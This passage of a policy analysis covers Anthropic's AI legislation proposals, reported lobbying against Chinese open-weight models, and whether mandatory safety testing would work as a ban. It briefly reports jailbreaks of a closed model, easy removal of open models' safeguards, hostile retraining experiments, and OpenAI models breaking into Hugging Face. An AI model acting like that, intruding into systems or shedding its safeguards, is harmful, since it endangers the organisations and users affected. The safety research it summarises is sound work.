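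The two companies clashed over Massachusetts legislation in July 2026. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, a large economic development bill, already contained a committee's proposed rules for frontier developers, including a safety framework, but it left outside audits for a commission to study. Senators dropped the commission and added the much stronger requirements in the Massachusetts Senate's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026). Large frontier developers would have to publish a risk report every 180 days, undergo a yearly compliance audit, and have an outside organisation evaluate the dangers of their models at least every 120 days.

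Much of the amendment follows Anthropic's June framework, in places almost word for word. In both, the evaluator must judge "the appropriateness and materiality of any redactions" and say whether it disagrees with the developer's claims. Both also include pooled funding, ratings for evaluators and a possible licensing system. The resemblance suggests that Anthropic's ideas considerably influenced the amendment, though it does not prove who drafted it.

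Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI wanted the state to follow the Illinois law instead. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared an Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. OpenAI also feared that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. Google opposed the proposal too, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

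The companies disagreed about who should judge the danger. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own rules. In Massachusetts, the evaluator would judge independently whether a model could contribute to a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but Ryan notes that the state could not use them to halt AI development. Massachusetts would thus adopt most of Anthropic's system of scrutiny but leave out the power to stop a model.

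An open-weight developer could publish its model under this law even after a damning evaluation. It would have to pay for the reviews, and a bad one might deter customers or strengthen a later lawsuit. The amendment does not exempt open-weight models.

A similar proposal in the Massachusetts House of Representatives, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, required evaluations only every 180 days. It combined California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations with the same revenue and spending figures as Anthropic's framework, and applied the security duty only to unreleased weights. The House passed its bill 148 to 2 without any rules for frontier AI. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), negotiators from the two chambers had still not agreed on a common text in early December. The bill will lapse if they do not finish by 5 January 2027.

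### The draft federal bill of October 2026

That autumn, Anthropic offered Congress a more precise version of the blocking power. In October it confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, which Politico had obtained. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could prohibit a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A company spokesperson told reporters that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

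This is a much higher standard than the "significant risk" in the June framework. It also resembles Anthropic's 2024 request that California limit the state's power to act before a model had done harm. The government might find it hard to prove that an unreleased open-weight model posed an imminent threat, since the danger would depend on what unknown people did with it later.

| Measure | Threshold | Power to stop a release | Treatment of open weights | Anthropic's position |
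|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | Covered. Developers had duties over cheaply modified copies, but the shutdown duty applied only to copies they controlled | Sought milder enforcement, then gave qualified support |
| *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024) | No figure | None specified | Different treatment only where tests show a different risk | Its own proposal |
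| Transparency framework (July 2025) | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research and capital spending | No | No separate rule in its main duties | Its own proposal |
| California SB 53 (2025, law) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Covered, but the security duty concerns unreleased weights | Endorsed |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, law) | Close to California's in the final version | In the first version only | Covered | Had doubts about the first version and supported the final law |
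| Illinois SB 315 (2026, law) | Audits above $500 million in revenue | No | Covered on similar terms to California | Supported after amendments |
| Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Yes in principle, with several possible methods | Neither mentioned nor exempted | Its own proposal |
| Massachusetts Senate amendment 471 (2026, pending) | Large frontier developers | No | No exemption | Supported |
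| Draft federal bill (October 2026) | Blocking only for an imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | Yes, through a judge | An order could stop further distribution by the developer but could not recall copies | Its own proposal |

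## Reported lobbying and what the US government did

Anthropic's proposals for legislation are on the public record, but what the company told officials in private is harder to establish. The public evidence consists of federally required lobbying disclosures and a few news reports with anonymous sources.

### A ban proposed every three to five months

Axios published the most damaging claim on 20 July, in its article on the administration's quarrel over Chinese AI. A source close to the administration said "leading AI labs or their allies" approached officials every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. If Anthropic proposed such a ban even once, Amodei's denial is false.

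But Axios did not name Anthropic in that sentence. An investor, a trade association or a friendly think tank could count as an ally, and a lab may not know everything its allies propose. Axios did not say whether the source took part in these conversations or heard about them from colleagues. The rest of the article is about Chinese models, so "open-source models" may also be shorthand for Chinese ones.

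At that rate, there would have been about four to six approaches in the eighteen months since President Trump returned to office. That many proposals should have left emails, slides or several officials who remembered them, but Axios cited none. Its source also seems to have disliked the restrictions, warning that the measures under discussion would have a chilling effect on American companies that relied on Chinese models. That is no reason to dismiss the claim, because someone who had helped fight off such proposals would be in a good position to know how many there were. But the claim depends on one unnamed person, and nobody can connect it to a particular company.

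That week, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. His statement did not cover OpenAI's lobbyists or Anthropic.

### "Raising concerns" or "restrict"

The New York Times report of 25 July has more sources and does name Anthropic. Other outlets have repeated it, some in much stronger words than others.

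In the text that The Business Times reprinted, five people said that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators by "raising concerns" about Chinese open-source models. The news aggregator Techmeme wrote in its headline that the companies were lobbying "to restrict open-source AI models". This wording presented the concerns as a request for restrictions and dropped the word "Chinese", so anyone who saw only the headline would have thought the accusation also covered Nvidia's and Mistral's models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* kept "Chinese" but also described the companies as lobbying to restrict the models.

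The idea of restriction had a basis in the reporting. *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the news site Ifeng's long Chinese-language account of the article, reports that three people described closed-door meetings about Chinese open-source software. In those meetings, executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors in the two companies, tried to persuade regulators to place more restrictions on the software, citing worries about the global economy, AI safety and national security.

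Five people supported the claim about concerns and three the claim about restrictions, and the three may have been among the five. Ifeng also relays a separate statement that OpenAI's allies were quietly lobbying for restrictions while Altman and other executives publicly supported open source. OpenAI is the only company Ifeng accused of lobbying in its headline.

The three people's claim is the strongest evidence against Anthropic in the reporting on its lobbying, because they named the company and described a request for government action. But the claim is vague on the point in dispute, since "restrictions" could mean a ban on business use, a place on the Entity List, limits on what federal agencies may buy, or penalties for distillation. Anthropic was openly asking for government action against distillation. If its executives asked for the same thing in private, the report and Amodei's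 post are consistent.

If Anthropic asked officials to keep Chinese models away from American businesses, Amodei's post looks much worse, because he would have been publicly dismissing a measure his company had sought. His more narrowly worded denial would still be true.

The New York Times returned to the subject in August, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on "Chinese rivals", according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. That wording is broader still, because it also covers limits on chip sales, which Anthropic had publicly supported for years. The newspaper drew on more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta were by then organising against the two labs, so some of its sources may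 have worked for companies that opposed them.

Anthropic declined to comment for the August article. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models had a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. It had said much the same to Axios in July. Companies often decline to discuss private meetings, so Anthropic's doing so isn't an admission. But it could have answered the three people directly by saying that it had never asked for restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

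### Bringing competitors under review

*OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, published by The Information in late July, reports a different aim. The administration was then finishing a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The Information's sources said both companies wanted the reviews to also cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. The two labs had discussed how government and industry could develop an evaluation to identify models that needed an extended review, based on their abilities in cybersecurity and other areas that affect national security. Some competitors thought the government should concentrate on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were considered the most capable.

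This part of the reported lobbying best fits Anthropic's public statements, since Amodei also wanted tests for every sufficiently capable model. It would equally suit a company that expected to face reviews anyway and didn't want its competitors to escape them. On Chinese open models, The Information reported only that the labs were "raising alarms", which is close to the milder wording in The New York Times.

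None of these reports names a witness who heard Anthropic ask for a ban or reproduces a document in which Anthropic asked for one. The October draft bill, the leaked text known to be Anthropic's, would let a judge block models that posed an imminent threat of mass harm.

### What the lobbying disclosures can show

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company that employs its own lobbyists files a report every quarter. The company estimates its lobbying spending and lists the issues and bills its lobbyists worked on, along with the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to say which officials the lobbyists met or what they asked for.

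Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Several of the subjects it listed, including defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", came from its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. It also listed national security, export controls, energy infrastructure, permitting and legislation in general terms.

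Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts the total for the half-year at more than $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million for all of 2025. The company focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and also disclosed work on defence procurement, AI in health care and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme. Its lobbyists met members of the House and Senate and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

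Axios did not highlight open-weight models as a lobbying subject in either quarter, but that is weak evidence that Anthropic did not lobby on them. A lobbyist could discuss Kimi's developer under "export controls", which include the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the testing of open models under "AI safety standards".

The meetings are also weak evidence against Anthropic. Officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House later argued over Chinese models, but in June Anthropic had a separate, urgent reason to talk to them. According to Axios, the Fable 5 shutdown had set off a scramble to negotiate.

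The second quarter also ended on 30 June, more than two weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so the spending figures that appeared during the July dispute cannot include lobbying about that model. Spending by major AI companies spiked in the third quarter, which includes July, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

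Even a complete set of filings would not include everything The New York Times described. If an investor in Anthropic called the Treasury on his own behalf, the call would not appear in Anthropic's report. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying is not a lobbyist under the act, so the company does not have to list him as one.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone was now spending more on lobbying than Nvidia. But Meta, Google and Microsoft, which sided with Nvidia on open weights and signed the industry letter, together reported $12.25 million in the second quarter, about six times Anthropic's total. Large technology companies lobby on many issues, including copyright and child safety, and the totals don't show how much they spent on open models. Still, the totals make it hard to argue that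 Anthropic could get its way simply by outspending the other side.

### The measures dropped in 2025

Parts of the US government wanted to act against Chinese models well before K3. Axios described four measures that officials considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered a public advisory on the threat from Chinese labs.
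- The White House considered its executive order on liability for companies that host Chinese models.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains to target Chinese open-source models.

The advisory would have had no legal force, but few corporate lawyers would have ignored it. The effect of an Entity List listing is less certain. Axios' source said it would effectively cut off American access to the labs without a licence. But the list mainly controls what Americans supply to a foreign company, and a business that already has a copy of the weights may not need to supply the lab with anything.

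Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Axios did not report that any company had drafted or requested them, although the repeated approaches its source described would have happened during much of the same period.

Another attempt went further in 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

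### Revival and retreat after Kimi K3

By July, some of the officials who had blocked the earlier measures had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument, but the administration was still divided. A senior White House official described the debate to WIRED as "an argument with ten sides."

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took a hard line and focused on distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was perhaps the most aggressive, though he also told colleagues that the United States and its allies had to develop their own open-weight models faster. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick looked for ways to encourage leading American labs to release such models. He also played down K3, saying it performed worse than the best American models on important tests. Sacks agreed and wrote on 23 July that "the Kimi Panic needs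 to stop". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, usually made the final decision.

Axios reported that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly evaluated K3 and found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. The finding supported Lutnick, at least on hacking, and weakened the case for treating K3 as an emergency.

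According to The Decoder, five people told The New York Times that officials had nevertheless discussed measures including sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The cloud ban could have been especially effective against K3, because large American hosts could not have made the separate agreement that Moonshot's licence requires. Customers would then have had to use a smaller host or find the hardware to run K3 themselves.

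After Silicon Valley protested publicly and privately, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Executives at the large technology companies worked out their arguments in messages, phone calls and video conferences, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump in the last week of July.

The protest probably influenced the decision, but the administration had shown doubts about a broad ban before the industry letter appeared. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covert copying that week, but also wrote that legitimate distillation played "a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". By 25 July four people had told The New York Times that officials were leaning against a blanket ban and preferred to handle Chinese open models as a national security matter.

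The White House also had a diplomatic reason to wait, because President Xi was due to visit in September. Industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then. The same concern about Beijing had stopped the Entity List additions in June, before there was a campaign for open weights on this scale.

### The August framework

An executive order in early June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials showed the framework to companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

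The framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after their release. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* also reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that the government planned to review only closed models.

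During a review, the developer would keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used it. Anthropic would face these conditions if it submitted its next frontier model, but an American company that planned to publish an equally capable model's weights would not.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told the companies the administration was considering extending the framework to open-weight models. As long as the framework remained voluntary, extending it would not by itself stop anyone from publishing weights.

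The exemption made little difference for Chinese models because their developers had no reason to volunteer for an American review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He added that officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

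### The position by December 2026

By early December the administration had not announced a general ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. A company could still download K3 and run it on its own computers.

The government had acted on chips instead. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. With such a delay, American users would get fewer new Chinese models but keep the ones they had.

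### Whether Anthropic influenced the outcome

Anthropic's influence is clearest in the government's complaints about copying. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic is best placed to know which accounts extracted the model's outputs, so officials probably relied partly on its information. They used the accusation to justify threats of sanctions, and Anthropic had publicly asked for this general kind of action.

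The framework reportedly went against Anthropic's wishes. The Information's sources said Anthropic wanted reviews to cover more of its competitors, but the White House exempted open models entirely, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out too.

Outsiders cannot trace the framework's wording to a particular company because the White House has kept the framework secret. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies sent back edits to a draft, and that those who saw the final version in early August could not scan or photograph it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for a copy. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic argued against the exemption for open models, accepted it or did not raise it.

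The administration was also unlikely to favour Anthropic. The company was suing the government over the Pentagon's supply chain label, and WIRED wrote that Lutnick had imposed the June export controls "to bring them to heel". Federal technical staff then spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic over Fable 5's safeguards, so the company had plenty of contact with officials, but it was under pressure from the government at the time.

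There is no public evidence that Anthropic caused any decision to restrict open-weight models as such. That does not settle what Anthropic asked for, because the harshest proposals of July failed or stalled, and a company can lobby for a measure that the government never adopts.

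## Whether mandatory safety testing would amount to a ban

Amodei has publicly asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, though outsiders may never learn what Anthropic asked officials for in private. Anthropic and defenders of open weights disagree mainly about this request. Amodei presents testing as an alternative to a ban, while his critics expect it to work as a ban on the strongest open models.

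A testing law could impose the same duties on every developer and still produce opposite results for two copies of the same model.

### Why identical models can get different results

Customers always use a closed model with the developer's filters and account monitoring, so a tester can reasonably judge it with those protections on.

A published model loses those protections. Its trained refusals stay in the weights, but users can often reverse them easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study from the UK AI Security Institute. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, mentions research from that May with the same finding. A tester therefore has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and to measure what the model can do without them.

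Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of hacking and biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Suppose a testing law allows models to answer at most 20% of the questions correctly on a test of hazardous knowledge, and two companies have trained identical models. Without safeguards, each model answers 70% correctly.

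The first company keeps the weights private and sells the model behind filters. The tester gets correct answers to only 2% of the questions, so the model passes. The second company wants to publish the weights. The tester has to assume that users will run the model without filters, so the relevant score is 70% and the model fails. The second company then trains another version without the hazardous material in its training data. This version scores 15% with no safeguards, and the company can publish it.

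The hypothetical law has no provision on openness, and the second company can still release a model. But it has paid for two training runs, and its published model contains less knowledge of the subject than the first company's. If the hazardous knowledge is also useful for making vaccines, the first company can offer the full model to laboratories it has vetted, but the second company's users don't get that knowledge from its model.

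There is also reason to doubt the 2% score. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had deliberately reduced their refusals, and Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. If skilled testers could get 30% of the answers through the first company's filters, its model should fail too. Testers who trusted a closed developer's filters without trying to get past them would give closed models an unfair advantage.

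### A ban on openness or on danger

Critics have a strong argument that such a test would be a de facto ban. If officials set the limit at the point where the best closed models become dangerous without their safeguards, open models would reach it some months later, and any further improvement would put them over. The law would then hold open models at that level in the tested subjects, while the paid closed models could keep improving with their filters in place.

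Before Kimi K3 appeared, Nathan Lambert predicted in Interconnects that government officials would most likely "ban or indefinitely delay" open-weight models above a certain level of capability. He thought any such ban would be a big mistake.

Techdirt (2026), a technology policy site, argued that legally required testing can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage, which would leave the market to a few providers. On this view, a developer might abandon a model that would have passed the tests.

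The computing for the tests is fairly cheap. According to AISI, one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Expert staff, legal advice and delays cost much more, but a company that can pay to train a frontier model can probably afford them. Techdirt's objection would be stronger if the law also covered small developers. A large developer's greatest expense would be retraining a model that had failed.

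Amodei replied in his July post for Anthropic that testing would restrict dangerous abilities, whoever had them, and exempt weaker models. Mishcon de Reya called this "the right structure" and a genuine attempt to answer the charge of regulatory capture. The firm also thinks a rule based on capability is easier to justify legally than one based on openness, because regulators usually care about foreseeable harm rather than how a company licenses its product.

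At least one open-weight developer has asked for something similar. At a meeting about the government's review programme on 9 June, a representative of Reflection AI argued that open models should get exemptions based on their capabilities, according to a report that Lambert quotes. The company evidently preferred this to a rule that treated every open model as a threat.

Amodei has a good answer to the claim that testing would end open-weight AI, since most developers could continue to publish their models. His answer is weaker against the narrower complaint that the strongest open models would disappear. He could reply that dangerous models should disappear, but defenders of open weights would still be right that the law had removed them. Whether the law would have to remove them depends on how well developers can remove a dangerous ability without ruining the rest of the model.

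### Research on safer open models

Retraining can undo a model's refusal to answer because the information is still in its weights. If the model was never trained on the hazardous material, retraining can recover much less.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on biological threats. The researchers used a multi-stage filter to remove text about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Earlier protections, added after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities.

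Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, told the University of Oxford that safeguarding open-weight models was "a remaining massive challenge" and that the study made "a significant stride" towards meeting it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects less against people who already have good sources and need help understanding them.

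It is also inflexible, because each training run produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants a full version for vetted laboratories and a filtered version for everyone else has to train twice, as the second company did in the invented example.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the research Amodei mentioned in July, describes a method called GRAM that is meant to avoid this expense. Most of the team worked at AE Studio, and two worked at Anthropic, which also helped provide computing power.

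For each hazardous subject, the researchers add a module, a small group of extra weights spread throughout the model. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training then always adjusts the module but only sometimes adjusts the general weights (half the time in the team's main experiment on real data). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can keep for trusted users or delete before publishing the weights.

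That experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text, plus roughly 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. One training run produced all the versions needed for the comparison, while filtering required five runs.

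They then tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens of further training. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering. A method that tries to erase knowledge after training did much worse, and the retraining reversed most of its effect. The researchers describe this as a test against a limited adversary, and expect that someone with far more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

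For real developers, GRAM's most useful result may be that it works better than filtering when data is badly labelled, since nobody can perfectly sort trillions of words into safe and hazardous. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, filtering missed a lot of hazardous material. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. On the subjects they wanted to remove, where a lower score is better, the filtered models scored 0.85 and the GRAM models scored 0.60. A score of 0.60 is still far from zero because general knowledge of language and science helps with any subject.

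Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 560 times as many. Removal appeared to work better in larger models, but only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. They warn that in absolute terms, larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. This matters because a legal limit would probably be absolute. A filtered model could score 15% and its successor 25%, even with equally careful filtering.

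The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, so their figures don't show how a GRAM model would score on a test of dangerous tasks. They also have not established how the method works with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

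Some knowledge may also be too closely tied to useful abilities for any method to separate the two. This is probably a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology. Most customers can do without detailed virology, but many want a model that writes and repairs software, and the same skill helps find and exploit flaws. The evidence so far suggests that strict limits on biological knowledge might still allow strong, filtered open models. A strict limit on hacking ability could come much closer to banning the best open models for programming.

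### Where officials set the limit

K3 has already had a test of this kind. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking abilities, though neither had the power to block the release.

CAISI (2026) explains that the American closed models in the comparison ran with their service's safeguards disabled so the testers could measure the most each model could do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

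One test contained 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The testers gave the model a flaw and measured how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model in cybersecurity, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

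The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven of ten. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result shows that K3 could attack small, badly protected systems once someone had given it initial access.

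A regulator could have used these results to approve or block K3, depending on where it set the limit. If the limit were completing the network attack even once, K3 would fail. Four publicly released closed models had also completed it, but their developers could have argued that filters kept them under the limit. If the limit were taking full control of a victim's machine in the browser test, K3 would pass easily. Mishcon de Reya favours a high limit because it thinks the case for restrictions becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at attacking systems.

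The joint evaluation was preliminary and covered only cybersecurity, so it did not test whether K3 could help with a biological weapon, the danger Amodei emphasised in July.

A fixed limit would also affect more models over time. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that open models had fallen further behind.

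Both estimates suggest that any limit the closed frontier has recently passed will start to affect open models within about half a year. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a gap of six to seven months, open models would reach that level late in the year, although AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether they would repeat the jump. At the end of October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

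Officials could raise a cybersecurity limit as defenders repaired their systems. The limit would then delay open models rather than ban them permanently. Officials would have less room to do this in biology, because defences there take far longer to build.

### The tester and the power to block

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes two American proposals for who should run the tests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors. Anthropic's June framework also relied on independent evaluators.

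An industry body would need careful rules to prevent closed labs from setting the limits for their open competitors. Mishcon de Reya thinks AI labs should not choose the thresholds alone. Even the companies asking for regulation have not worked out many of these details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the framework OpenAI published shortly before Anthropic's describes the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and organisations that would do the testing.

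Without those details, a developer can't know whether its next model will be legal to publish. A company might not spend hundreds of millions of dollars training an open model that an official could later block. This uncertainty could reduce the number of open releases even if the regulator never rejected a model.

David Sacks's complaint about a "DMV for AI" was partly about waiting times. The two institutes published their first results on K3 a week after its launch, which suggests that the tests themselves can be quick. But delays can also come after testing. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the government for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do. If an American developer had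 needed permission to publish, the same indecision would have worked as a ban. A legal deadline, after which the developer could publish without waiting for permission, would mostly remove this danger.

The former official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI. If the government paid for the tests, Techdirt's concern about small competitors would also be weaker.

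Enforcement power matters at least as much as the test itself, because an agency can keep a model's weights off the internet only if it can forbid deployment. Anthropic has proposed a power to forbid deployment, but its October draft bill would let a judge use it only against an imminent threat of mass harm. Many strong open models could probably remain legal under that standard, even if they failed a stricter test of hazardous knowledge.

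*Test, Standardize, Restrict* sets out a gradual route from voluntary tests to restrictions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would issue standards for trustworthy models. It cannot make the standards binding, but cloud companies and large customers might adopt them, and the government could later require them in its own contracts. The Commerce Department could then use the test results to justify barring American companies from hosting particular Chinese models. It used the same powers in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and in 2025 against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars.

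The former official would also test for much more than Amodei proposed. Models would have to be shown to be resistant to manipulation, free of hidden backdoors and not ideologically aligned with a foreign adversary. The article cites CAISI's finding that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and concludes that no Chinese model tested so far "would come close" to passing.

If officials made political bias part of a mandatory test, the test would work as a ban on Chinese models. It would also no longer match the testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks that Amodei requested, because a model can misrepresent Chinese history without being able to help anyone build a weapon. American companies may still have good reasons to care about political bias in a model.

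### Models from outside the United States

An American agency could order Nvidia or Reflection AI not to publish a model, but it has no such authority over Moonshot. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes to deal with this by requiring every model, Chinese or American, to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control before companies could offer it in the United States. Officials could withdraw a model from the market if later tests revealed a flaw.

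This could give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. Moonshot stands to earn money from large American hosts under its K3 licence if the model is legal. The government could also download an open model and test it without the developer's help.

If a Chinese open model failed the proposed tests, however, the main penalty would be to stop American businesses from offering or using it. That is awkward for Amodei, who in July had rejected much the same measure because it would not stop criminals. The restriction could still protect American customers from an unsafe product.

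Amodei's own solution is global testing. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a neutral technical agency whose results all governments would accept, and recommends that officials use talks planned for September to invite China to help design it. China already requires any company, including a foreign one, to submit an AI model to the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public there. But that agency checks whether a model obeys China's rules on political and other content, so an agreement on biological weapons would require new tests and a good deal of trust.

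Without such an agreement, a strict American test would mainly restrict American developers. Their best open models trailed the Chinese ones in July, so a high limit might not affect them for some time. Once it did, American companies could not publish models as strong as those Chinese labs were still releasing. American businesses that wanted open weights would then depend even more on foreign suppliers.

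Beijing may limit open-weight models for its own reasons. Uren mentioned reports in July that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new ones. He doubts it will long tolerate the release of increasingly powerful hacking tools whose safeguards anyone can remove, and he expects the steady flow of highly capable open models to end.

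## How limits on distillation and chips affect open-weight models

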